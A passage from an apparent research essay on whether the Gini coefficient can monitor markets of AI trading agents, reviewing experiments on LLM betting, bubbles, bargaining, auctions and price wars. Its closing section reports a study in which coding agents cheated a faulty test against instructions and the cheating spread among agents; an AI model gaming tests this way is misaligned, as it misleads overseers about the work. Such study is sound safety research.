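A hypothetical bet doesn't show how an agent behaves after losing money. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested this by giving six models 100 dollars each to play a slot machine. It paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so the models lost an average of 10% of each bet. They could stop at any time. When every bet was 10 dollars, between 0 and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could bet anything from 5 to 100 dollars, between 5% and 72% did.

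After a loss, models that chose their own bets raised the fraction of their balance that they bet by 58% on average. This average counts decreases as zero, so the net change was smaller. With fixed bets, the fraction rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk. Models also raised the fraction by 28% after a win.

Further tests on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggest that the harm comes from being able to change the stake between rounds. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when the stake was fixed at 70 dollars, in 5% when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again each round. In a separate investment game, asking the models to set their own profit target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%.

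These were small or older models, playing a game that players should quit early. But if trading agents behaved similarly, the poorest would take the biggest risks, the pattern for which Fuentes and colleagues found a Gini of 0.85. In a fair market, balances spread at a rate proportional to the square of the stake, so a 58% increase in the stake would make them spread about 2.5 times as fast.

An agent's stated strategy may also differ from what it does. In *KellyBench* (2026), which tests models on a long series of sports bets, the Kelly rule appeared in nearly every model's reasoning, but many models then bet fixed amounts or round numbers. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for a cautious version of the rule but never managed to run it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one football match. An operator should therefore estimate stakes from the trade log instead of the agents'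 descriptions of their strategies.

### Adapting to other agents

Agents also respond to each other. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated asset market in which six agents repeatedly predict the price over 50 rounds. The asset's dividends make it worth 60, but its market price depends on the average prediction, so optimism can sustain itself. Agents earn more when their predictions are accurate.

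In markets where all six agents ran on the same model, five of the 15 models tested produced price bubbles, three kept prices at or very near 60, and seven did neither. Saxena and colleagues then combined six models, only two of which had produced bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs, and in 12% of runs the volatility came after a fairly calm first half.

Some models changed strategy depending on which other models were in the market. Gemini 3 Flash always predicted 60 in a market of its own copies, but began to follow the trend when placed with five copies of the bubble-prone Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini made a similar switch. Gemini's switch made the bubbles sharper, while GPT-5 Mini's made them form more slowly.

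The results of this experiment matter for setting a baseline, even though the agents make forecasts and don't choose stakes, and Saxena and colleagues don't report a Gini. An operator needs to test the models together rather than average separate tests, because a model may behave differently in a mixed market. The operator also needs to run the right mixture more than once, because identical starting conditions can lead to calm or to a bubble.

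### What would a model update do to the baseline?

If a thousand agents learn independently, some will become bolder and others more cautious, and many of these changes will cancel out. But if they all run on the same model, an update from its provider can change them all on the same day. Even a small update can matter. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when Saxena and colleagues turned off its reasoning mode and changed nothing else. Buchanan and Foster also show that fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can give a model a chosen attitude to risk.

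In the yard-sale market with stakes of 10% and a levy of 0.1% per trade, the Gini settles at 0.62. An update that halved the agents' stakes would lower it to about 0.42. Because the levy is so small, this change would take roughly a thousand trades per agent, and the slow drift could look like the gradual build-up of a monopoly.

In a fair market without a levy, the update would instead change how fast the Gini rises. Doubling the stakes makes it rise about four times as fast per trade. An operator who had fitted a baseline to the number of trades would then see the Gini rise above that baseline and might suspect cheating. Plotting the baseline against the running total of squared stakes would largely correct for this, because that total also grows four times as fast. The operator could calculate the total from the balances and the amount of wealth transferred in each trade. If agents are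 buying goods or data, however, the operator would first have to value what they bought.

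## What changes when some agents trade better than others?

The fair-trade results assume that no agent has a lasting advantage in skill. If one agent regularly charges more and pays less than its partners would, its expected balance rises with every trade and theirs fall. The Gini may then rise faster than it would through luck alone if the better traders start out rich, or it may fall if they start out poor.

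The proof that the expected Gini cannot fall assumes that each agent's expected balance stays the same. When some agents trade better than others, the expected balances change and may become more equal.

Suppose an agent overcharges another by δ credits and nobody's rank changes. From the sorting formula for the Gini, the change is

$$\Delta G = \frac{2\,\delta\,(r_{\text{gainer}} - r_{\text{loser}})}{N^2\mu}$$

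where r is an agent's rank, counted from the poorest. Take the five agents with 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 credits, whose Gini is 0.5. If the richest overcharges the agent with 2 credits by half a credit, the Gini rises to 0.52. If the agent with 2 credits does the same to the richest, the Gini falls to 0.48. The exploitation is equally bad in both cases, but an operator watching the Gini would see the market get worse in one and better in the other.

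Over many trades, the Gini can fall and then rise. Suppose half the agents are skilled but start with only 20% of the wealth, and wealth is spread evenly within each half. The Gini starts at 0.3. If the skilled half's wealth grows 1% faster per round and we ignore luck, the two halves draw level after about 139 rounds, when the Gini is 0. After another 139 rounds, the Gini is back at 0.3, but the skilled agents now hold 80% of the wealth and the other half's share is still shrinking. The Gini alone therefore doesn't show which group is richer.

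Skill differs from wealth-attained advantage, which gives the richer partner better odds because it is richer. An agent that loses its money loses that advantage but keeps its bargaining skill. An operator could tell the two apart by giving extra money to randomly chosen agents, as Regmi and colleagues did in their simulated town, and checking whether those agents then got better deals.

Skill doesn't guarantee survival in a yard-sale market. A skilled agent that has become very poor will typically recover only if its win rate exceeds the critical probability for its stake.

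### How large is a better model's advantage?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured the advantage with real people and real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each got a $100 budget and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents running on Claude then posted listings, haggled and closed deals for a week without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals the employees honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

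That was one of four markets running in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Without random assignment, people with better goods to sell might have ended up with the better model.

Opus users each closed about two more deals than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was more than a tenth of the mean price, 20.05 dollars. One buyer paid 38 dollars for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and 65 dollars for the same bike when Opus sold it.

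Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This gap is larger than the estimates for identical items, probably because the two groups traded different goods. Those estimates cover only completed deals, which were not a random sample, and Anthropic notes that they could be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities.

People whose Haiku agents got them worse deals didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both parties, participants rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices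 that aggressive sellers had set.

An operator therefore can't count on complaints to reveal exploitation. Anthropic didn't report a Gini, but we can make a rough estimate to see whether it would reveal the exploitation. Participants averaged between five and six deals per market, so an edge of about $2.50 per deal adds up to about $14 over the week. If half the participants had each model and everyone started with $100, that gap would produce a Gini of about 0.035.

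Most of the inequality in cash balances would come from who happened to buy and who happened to sell, which would hide the effect of better trading. The average participant spent 58 dollars, and someone who sells a bike for 65 dollars has more cash but no bike.

The experiment also can't show what happens over a longer period, because it lasted one week and nobody could use the profits from one market to trade on a larger scale in the next. If agents can reinvest what they win, the gap grows exponentially, rather than in the straight line it would have followed if the Opus agents had kept gaining 14 dollars a week.

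### How an edge compounds

Betting markets are the easiest place to see this, because an agent's skill there is simply the accuracy of its beliefs. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study agents that stake the Kelly fraction of their wealth on whether an event will happen. If agent i thinks the probability is pᵢ and the market price implies a probability of p_m, its wealth after the event is

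$$w_i' = \frac{p_i}{p_m}\,w_i$$

If the event doesn't happen, the multiplier is (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p_m). The market price is the average of the agents' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

For example, suppose two equally rich Kelly bettors put the probability of an event at 80% and 50%. The market price is then 65%. If the event happens, the more confident agent's wealth grows by 23% and the other's shrinks by 23%. Kelly betting moves wealth between agents as Bayes' law moves belief between hypotheses, so our trust in two experts who made these forecasts would change by the same percentages if we had trusted them equally at the start.

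In one simulation, 100 agents started with equal wealth and random fixed beliefs about the probability of an event, which was actually 50%. After 15 rounds the event had happened ten times, and the wealth distribution closely matched the likelihood curve for ten successes in 15 trials. That curve implies a Gini of about 0.64. The richest agents believed the probability was about two thirds. They were wrong but had been lucky, and the agents who were right would need more rounds to overtake them.

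Wealth moves to better-informed agents more slowly when agents bet cautiously. When Beygelzimer and colleagues had agents bet only a fifth of the Kelly stake, wealth after 150 rounds was much more evenly spread than among agents betting the full stake. They show that betting a fraction of the Kelly stake is the same as betting the full stake on a compromise between one's own belief and the market price, so better-informed agents have less to win from cautious ones.

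### Does what an agent knows determine what it earns?

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 and published the predictions and pass marks before running the experiment. The agents bet in a parimutuel market, where, as at a racetrack, all bets go into one pool and those who backed the actual outcome share it in proportion to their bets. Three coin tosses determined which of eight equally likely states was the outcome, and each agent saw part of the evidence.

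An agent's wealth is multiplied each round by the fraction it bet on the true state, divided by the market's average bet on that state. When we compare the logarithms of two agents' growth, the market average is the same for both and cancels. What remains is

$$g_a - g_b = I_a - I_b$$

where g is an agent's average logarithmic growth per round and I is the information in its stated beliefs, meaning how far they depart on average from the starting odds. Both are in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Learning the result of one fair coin toss is worth ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

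Qian compared pairs of agents that saw different tosses, overlapping tosses, the same toss or noisy readings. The two sides of the equation never differed by more than 0.046 nats, just within the pass mark of 0.05. This is a limited test, because the equality must hold if the agents' probabilities are exactly right given their evidence, and Qian calculated both sides from the same stated probabilities. So the result mainly shows that the model interprets its evidence almost perfectly.

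A live market with actual bets was a better test of what happens to wealth. In it, three agents saw the same coin toss through sensors of different quality and traded for 40 rounds.

| Sensor | Information per round (nats) | Predicted wealth after 40 rounds, relative to the best-informed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.693 | 1 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.368 | 1/440,000 |
| Wrong 25% of the time | 0.131 | about 1/6,000,000,000 |

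The two best-informed agents differ by 0.325 nats per round. Over 40 rounds that adds up to 13 nats, so the better-informed of the two should end up with about e¹³ (440,000) times as much money as the other. In all five runs, the agent with the perfect sensor finished with at least 99.9% of the money.

At the predicted rates, the Gini would typically be about 0.50 after five rounds and 0.64 after ten, close to the three-agent maximum of 0.67.

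The outcome confirms the prediction of who wins, but not the predicted speed. In one run, the two agents with noisy sensors tied at zero, whereas the law predicts small but unequal balances. They may have bet everything on their readings instead of hedging. An agent that bets everything every round, using a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, has a 98.5% chance of going broke within 40 rounds.

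A simpler fault spoiled an earlier attempt. Only 36% of the agents' bets were readable, because many agents reached their output limit while reasoning, before they had stated a bet. The software replaced the missing bets with even ones, which then determined how wealth moved. Qian discarded the results and ran the market again with better instructions. In a commercial market, an agent with the same fault would look like an unskilled trader.

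#### Equal information, unequal wealth

In a separate market, two agents saw the same coin toss and should have stayed equally rich. They did in two of the four runs that Qian could score. In the others they split their combined wealth 75 to 25 and 37.5 to 62.5. (In a fifth run, nobody had bet on the state that occurred, so there was no way to divide the pool.)

Qian attributes the gap between copies of the same model to randomness in the model's output combined with all-or-nothing betting. Two copies given the same evidence sometimes place different bets, and a copy that puts everything on a losing state can't bet again. The final balances fit this explanation only partly, since neither copy ended with nothing. But randomness can create a lasting gap without a total loss. If the copies bet differently once and identically afterward, the gap remains because agents with equal information grow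 their wealth at equal rates.

Identical agents can end up with lasting differences in wealth that look like differences in skill. To tell luck from skill, an operator would have to examine each agent's wealth from round to round and check whether it kept gaining on the others, as a skilled agent does, or gained once and then kept pace.

### How small an edge is enough?

By the same law, an agent with an edge of 0.01 nats per round over another becomes a thousand times as rich after about 690 rounds. With an edge of 0.001 nats, this takes about 6,900 rounds. Software agents that trade every few seconds could complete either number of rounds within a day.

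An agent's share of the wealth can fall toward zero even if its competitors' edge over it shrinks over time. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies agents that learn how to invest while competing in the same market. An agent's regret is how far the logarithm of its wealth falls below the logarithm of what it would have had with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. An agent survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. Otherwise its share of the wealth goes to zero.

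Suppose one agent's regret after T rounds is ln T and another's is 2 ln T. Both are excellent learners by the usual standards of machine learning, since their average regret per round vanishes. But their regrets differ by ln T, so if they start with equal wealth, the better one is T times as rich after T rounds, or 1,000 times as rich after 1,000 rounds. An agent's success in a market depends on how good it is compared with its rivals, so an agent that would prosper among weak traders can lose everything among slightly stronger ones.

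The winner may also change when conditions do. Easley and colleagues show that a Bayesian learner, which starts with a list of possible models of the world and updates its confidence in each, drives out more cautious learners if the true model is on its list. If the list misses the true model, even by a small margin, the Bayesian disappears instead. Tiny random errors in its updates have the same effect. A single change in the environment can also hurt it badly, because by then it has practically ruled out the model it now needs.

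### What keeps skilled agents from taking everything?

Fernholz (2016), in *A Statistical Model of Inequality*, gives a general condition for a stable distribution of wealth, without assuming how people earn or trade. Let αₖ be the average growth rate of whoever is in k-th place, minus the growth rate of the whole economy. The distribution is stable only if

$$\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_k < 0$$

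for every k smaller than the population. So the richest agent must on average grow more slowly than the economy, the top two must do so together, and so on down the list. If the condition fails, some group at the top can pull away and eventually hold all the wealth. Even equal growth rates concentrate wealth, as Cardoso and colleagues also found.

A stable market can still include skilled agents, but they have to lose their growth advantage once they reach the top. They might run out of good deals, for example, or pay a levy. The average logarithmic gap between neighbours in the ranking is then

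$$\frac{\sigma_k^2}{-4(\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_k)}$$

where σₖ measures how much the gap fluctuates. If it fluctuates by 20% per period and the richest agent grows 2 percentage points more slowly than the economy, the average gap is 0.5, which makes the richest agent about 1.6 times as rich as the runner-up. If the richest lags by only 1 point, the ratio is 2.7.

Because inequality depends so much on how fast the wealth of the richest grows, a tax on them alone can have a large effect. Fernholz estimates that a capital tax of 1–2% on the richest 1% of American households would substantially reduce inequality, although the estimate does not account for any change in their behaviour.

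Turnover also limits how much wealth the better traders accumulate. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models an economy in which people have finite lives and new ones keep arriving. Those with accurate beliefs die before they can profit fully from them, and the paper concludes that prices then reflect the views of people who were right in the past. Markets where owners often close accounts or replace their agents might work the same way, with a Gini well below what the skill gap would eventually produce without turnover.

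### Would agents respond smoothly to a levy or a bonus?

In the yard-sale model with a levy, the Gini changes smoothly as the levy rises, so an operator could adjust the levy a little at a time. Qian's other experiment gives a reason to doubt that the Gini would change as smoothly with real agents.

Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions arranged in a line. The reward grew with each step towards position 12, while a bonus representing an overseer's control was available only at position 0. Agents also earned a little for choosing the same position as their neighbours. According to the theory being tested, the agents would spread out, and their average distance from position 0 would change gradually as the reward and the bonus changed.

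The agents hardly spread out. In 72 runs across nine combinations of reward and bonus, the variance of their positions was never as high as the theory required, and it was usually zero. When the bonus was larger than the highest reward, all 20 agents went to position 0 in every run. When the bonus was smaller, they nearly always gathered at or near the reward's peak.

Where the two were close, the same settings could lead to either result. With a bonus of 6 and a top reward of 8.4, seven of eight runs ended near the peak and one ended almost entirely at position 0. Raising the bonus to 6.5 didn't help, but cutting the top reward to 2.4 brought every agent to position 0 in all eight runs. Qian calls this last comparison exploratory because the published plan had no usable rule for judging it.

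Part of this is unsurprising, since any agent that compares two payoffs and takes the larger will switch all at once when their order changes, and copies of one model will tend to switch together. The experiment was also small, with one model, 20 agents and 18 rounds. It tracked positions instead of wealth, so it produced no Gini. It could not confirm or refute the theory by its own rules, because the conditions the theory assumes never arose. Even so, an operator who raises a levy in small steps and sees no change in the Gini can't be sure the next step will be harmless.

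### Do language-model traders realise the gains from trade?

Most exchange models only redistribute wealth, but real trade also creates value. If a buyer would pay up to 100 credits for something that costs the seller 30, a sale creates 70 credits of value, and the price determines how they split it. A Haiku user who sold a broken bike for a poor price may still have been better off than if they had kept it.

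People are good at finding these gains. In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when someone accepts the other side's price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts how a few human traders who knew only their own values reached nearly full efficiency in Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments. In 1993, Gode and Sunder came close to the same efficiency with programs that bid at random, as long as the rules barred them from trading at a loss. Most of the efficiency therefore seemed to come from the market's rules rather than the traders' skill.

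Language models do worse in the same kind of market. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran Smith's experiment for five rounds with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all using the same model. Perfect trading would create $7.50 of value per round.

| Model | Share of possible gains realised, lowest to highest round |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36–67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58–83% |
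| GPT-5.4 mini | 79–91% |

The agents mostly improved their offers one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 agents usually refused the other side's price until the two prices were almost equal, and many rounds ended before they could trade. More time would probably have helped them. The smallest model did best, though Struski and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to compare model sizes.

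This result is compatible with the larger model's win in Project Deal. Anthropic measured how well each user did against others in a mixed market, whereas the double auction measures how much value a whole market creates when everyone uses the same model. One agent can gain by holding out for a better price, but if every agent does this, the market can lose many deals. A Gini of the balances would not reflect those missed deals, since an agent that doesn't trade keeps its money.

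#### Who gets the gains?

The rules also determine who benefits. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had four buyers and four sellers trade under five sets of rules, keeping values, costs and basic instructions the same. The table gives averages across the four models used.

| Rules | Share of possible gains realised | Buyers' share of realised gains |
|---|---|---|
| Call market: sealed offers, matched centrally | 88.6% | under half |
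| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | under half |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 14.3% |
| Bargaining in random pairs | 56.4% | about half |

The side that posted prices gave most of the gains to the other side, apparently because it made its offers generous enough to be accepted. If each side's gains were spread evenly among its members, the Gini of the gains would be 0.34 when sellers post prices and 0.36 when buyers do. The two values are almost the same, even though buyers gain more in the first case and sellers gain more in the second.

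No model was the best trader in every type of market. Gemini 2.5 Flash realised 100% of the gains in the call market but only 35% in the double auction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 realised 81% in the double auction and 33% in pairwise bargaining. An operator who changed the market's rules could therefore change which agents count as skilled, and the old baseline would no longer apply.

The division of gains can also shift while the rules stay the same. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulates participants who sell electricity to one another. With language-model bidders, the sellers' gains rose steadily throughout the simulation and the buyers' gains fell, because buyers kept accepting worse prices to avoid missing a trade. With a simple trial-and-error algorithm, the sellers' gains also rose at first, but mainly because more electricity was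 traded, and the buyers' gains stayed about the same.

### How the mix of strategies changes the Gini

*Modeling Inequality in Complex Networks of Strategic Agents using Iterative Game-Theoretic Transactions* (Kejriwal and Luo, 2025) combines trade that creates value with trade that only transfers it. Agents play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on three real networks of 4,000 to 6,000 members. If both agents cooperate, each receives 1 unit from a central bank. If one cooperates and the other defects, the defector takes 3 units from the cooperator. If both defect, each pays the bank 2 units.

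Every agent starts with 100 units and keeps one strategy throughout. Cooperators always cooperate and defectors always defect. Tit-for-tat agents copy their opponent's previous move, and the remaining quarter of the population chooses at random. The table gives the Gini after up to 1,000 rounds when the bank never runs out of money.

| Mix of strategies (plus 25% random) | Facebook friends | Physics co-authors | Bitcoin traders |
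|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 12.5% defectors, 37.5% cooperators, 25% tit-for-tat | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 12.5% defectors, 25% cooperators, 37.5% tit-for-tat | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 37.5% defectors, 12.5% cooperators, 25% tit-for-tat | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 37.5% defectors, 25% cooperators, 12.5% tit-for-tat | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The markets with the fewest defectors were the most unequal. Kejriwal and Luo explain that the bank can keep rewarding cooperating pairs forever. Agents with many neighbours collect these rewards more often because they get more chances to trade.

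The low Ginis in the other markets probably don't reflect shared prosperity. With 37.5% defectors, the payoffs imply that each agent would at first lose 1 to 2 units per round to the bank, enough to use up most of the agents' money in about a hundred rounds. In most runs the Gini did peak around round 100 and then fall. Kejriwal and Luo don't report how much money was left or how many agents were broke, so a final Gini of 0.07 is hard to interpret.

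Inequality also depends on which agents hold the well-connected positions. In other runs, Kejriwal and Luo gave one strategy to the best-connected third of agents, another to the middle third and another to the rest, again with some random players in each group. On the Bitcoin network with an unlimited bank, the Gini ended at 0.04 when the best-connected agents were defectors and at 0.70 when they were cooperators, although the overall mix of strategies was the same. The other two networks showed the same pattern less strongly. On the Facebook network, the Gini was about 0.4 when the best-connected agents were defectors and between 0.53 and 0.60 when they were cooperators.

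## Does a high Gini mean danger, and a low one safety?

The Gini is not a reliable sign of either danger or safety. A healthy market, a market that shuts out half its members and a market that one agent dominates can all have the same Gini. Several harms that researchers have recorded among AI agents would leave the Gini unchanged or even lower it.

Here are three economies of 100 agents, each with a Gini of about 0.5.

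| Economy | Richest agent's share | Poorest half's share | Agents with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agents trade at random | about 5% | about 15% | few or none |
| Half the agents have nothing and the rest are equal | 2% | 0% | 50 |
| One agent has 51% and the rest are equal | 51% | 25% | none |

When some agents have no wealth and the rest have equal amounts, the Gini is the fraction of agents with none. When one agent is richer than the others and the others have equal amounts, the Gini is that agent's share of the wealth minus its share of the population. For example, if one agent out of 100 holds 51% of the wealth, the Gini is 0.51 − 0.01 = 0.50.

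An operator who wants to prevent exclusion should worry about the economy where 50 agents have no money, and one who wants to prevent monopoly about the economy with a single dominant agent. If equal agents trade at random, there may be nothing to fix, because today's poor agents probably won't be poor later.

The Gini depends only on the sizes of the balances. It would be the same whether the agent with 51% of the money had been lucky, had cheated its customers or was holding it for the other 99 agents. It also leaves out what the money can buy. In an auction for scarce computing power, an agent with 51% can outbid all the others combined. If computing power is plentiful and has a fixed price, the same share gives the agent much less control over the others.

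### When does a high Gini mean trouble?

In a yard-sale market, trade shrinks as the Gini rises, and we can calculate by how much. The amount at stake is a fraction f of the smaller balance, and the smaller of two balances is half their sum minus half the gap between them. For a random pair in a large market, the sum averages 2μ, where μ is the mean balance, and the gap averages 2μG. The average amount that changes hands is therefore

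$$V = f\mu\,(1-G)$$

At a Gini of 0.5, each trade moves half as much money on average as it did when all the agents had equal amounts. At 0.9, it moves a tenth as much. *Effectiveness of wealth-based vs exchange-based tax systems in reducing inequality* (Dias and Gonçalves, 2023) describes full condensation, in which one agent holds all the money, as economic collapse.

The formula gives nearly the same trade volume for all three economies in the table, so volume would not distinguish them either. But in the economy with 50 broke agents, about three quarters of random meetings include at least one agent that can't pay, and those meetings produce no trade.

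The link between inequality and trade volume depends on the trading rule. *Wealth Distribution Models with Regulations* (2019) reports simulations in which liquidity can fall to zero under the yard-sale rule but never does when the loser pays its own full stake.

Trade can also stall when agents buy goods instead of gambling. Jerico, Landes and colleagues (2016), in *When does inequality freeze an economy?*, simulated agents, each with a fixed total wealth in cash and goods. The computer repeatedly picks a good and offers it to a random agent, which buys it if it has enough cash. Wealth follows a Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of agents with wealth above c is proportional to 1/c^β. Its Gini is 1/(2β − 1).

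The agents split into two groups. Those below a critical level of wealth, c*, have usually spent nearly all their cash, and those above it have cash to spare. If the poorest agent has a wealth of 1 and goods make up a fraction r of all wealth, then in a large market with cheap goods

$$c^* \approx \big[\beta(1-r)\big]^{-1/(\beta-1)}, \qquad p \approx \frac{r}{c^*}\cdot\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}$$

where p is the fraction of attempted purchases that succeed.

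| Gini of total wealth | Success rate when cash is a sixth of wealth | Success rate when cash is half of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 56% | nearly 100% |
| 0.50 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.71 | 0.2% | 23% |

In both columns, trade stops as the Gini approaches 1. At much lower values, the amount of cash in the market matters as much as the inequality. At a Gini of 0.5, 1.6% of agents are above the critical level when cash is scarce, compared with 42% when it is plentiful.

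An operator who can see only cash would get very different Gini values. By the same formulas, the Gini of cash balances is 0.996 in the market where 16% of purchases succeed and 0.89 in the market where 84% succeed. Both values look alarming, even though the second market works well.

Jerico and colleagues also note that money circulated more slowly in the United States over the decades when wealth became more concentrated. Many other things changed over those decades, so this is weak evidence. The simulation is better evidence about cause because it fixes each agent's wealth in advance, so slow trade cannot have produced the inequality.

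When an agent can't pay, the person it works for loses access to the market. The loss may be brief, since most owners of active x402 wallets top them up within a month, but an owner who can't afford another deposit stays shut out. Wealth also gives an agent bargaining power. If the economy with one giant has 100 credits, the giant has 51 and each of the others has about half a credit. The giant can turn down a bad price and wait, while an agent with half a credit may need to sell something before it can buy anything.

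### When is a high Gini harmless?

Sometimes one account is rich because it holds money for everyone. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested a shared treasury in a simulated fishery. Five language-model agents catch fish from one lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units per round. An agent that falls short and has no savings left drops out for good. The agents can write laws as short computer programs and vote on them.

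In the harshest version, the lake eventually can't feed all five agents. Without a starting treasury, 2.5% of runs lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. A starting treasury of 100 units raised this to 27.5%, and all five agents remained at the end in ten of the eleven successful runs. A monitor that counted the treasury as another agent would have shown a very rich participant in the group that did better.

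In many teams of AI agents, a coordinating agent might hold the budget and pay the others as they need money. Budgets also depend on the job. An agent that books business travel needs more money than one that buys weather data, so a market that serves both will be unequal before any trading starts.

Wealth can also flow to the agents that use it best. In Qian's betting market, the best-informed agent ended up with nearly all the money without cheating. Where richer bettors have more influence on the price, as in markets of Kelly bettors, such a shift makes the price more accurate. This helps anyone who relies on the price, but the owners of the losing agents have still lost their money. The price also depends on one agent's judgement, and nobody else has enough money to correct its mistakes.

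### Which harms can occur at a low Gini?

The Gini measures differences between agents, so it is least useful when they all make the same mistake. If a thousand agents each invest 100 credits in the same asset and it loses 90% of its value, the Gini is 0 both before and after the crash.

More capable models may be more prone to this. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They set aside the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and compared the rest. The more capable two models were, the more similar the rest of their trading was. Whether they came from the same company made no significant difference.

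Independent errors cancel out in a large population, but shared ones do not. If σ² is the variance of one agent's remaining behaviour and ρ is the average correlation between agents, the variance of the average over N agents is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Adding agents shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. In this experiment the second term was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021), so even an unlimited number of such agents would remove only about half the variance.

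Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders that bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the models kept the price closer to the asset's true value. But when every agent read the same false commentary, which claimed that the official estimate of this value was 25–30% too high, adding more models made prices less accurate. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

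The false commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so part of this result comes from agents following bad instructions. Each simulation also used copies of a single model, so it does not show that similarity between different capable models would cause the same damage. Ross and colleagues report no measure of inequality, but agents with the same model, starting money and information would probably make similar trades, which would keep their balances close together while the price was wrong.

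#### Price wars and fraud

Firms can also ruin each other at a low Gini. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms that started with $500 each and sold the same product for 365 days. A language model ran each firm, setting its price and ordering its stock every day. Each customer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest.

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price relative to unit cost |
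|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.9 |

The Gemini firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and most of them failed. The survivor then raised its price. GPT-5.4's firms followed a similar pattern. Each model had only three runs, but the gap between bankruptcy rates of 0% and 87% is large. Letting customers compare more firms made the price wars harder to stop.

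If five equal firms lose money at the same rate, their Gini stays at 0 until the first one fails. Their average balance would reveal the problem much earlier. When only one firm is left, the Gini is 0.8 if the operator still counts the four bankrupt firms and 0 if it doesn't.

Karten and colleagues also simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers, some of them fake identities that a single fraudster used to sell poor cars as good ones. Even with nine of the twelve identities, the fraudster took only 10–17% of the sellers' revenue. If the nine shared 15% equally and the three honest sellers shared the other 85% equally, the Gini of seller revenue would be 0.6. The top three earners would all be honest, so an operator who investigated only them would miss the fraudster.

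Trade volume was more informative here. Buyers attempted about ten purchases per round when the fraudster had three identities and six when it had nine, because they declined more of the offers.

#### Cheating that spreads

Some harms don't involve balances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by writing code that cheated, which its instructions forbade, but it could also report the fault.

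Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in the shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating spread even when the cheats were caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", cheated too.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. At least one model, Claude Opus 5.5, was not susceptible and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

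These agents earned no money, but if a marketplace had paid a fixed fee for code that passed the test, only the cheaters would have been paid. They would all have received the same amount, so the Gini of earnings would have been 1 minus the fraction that cheated. As cheating spread from 11% to 30% of agents, the Gini would have fallen from 0.89 to 0.70. If 94% had cheated, it would have been 0.06. An operator who treated a falling Gini as good news would have mistaken the spread of cheating for an improvement.

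### Can the Gini show whether the right agents are winning?

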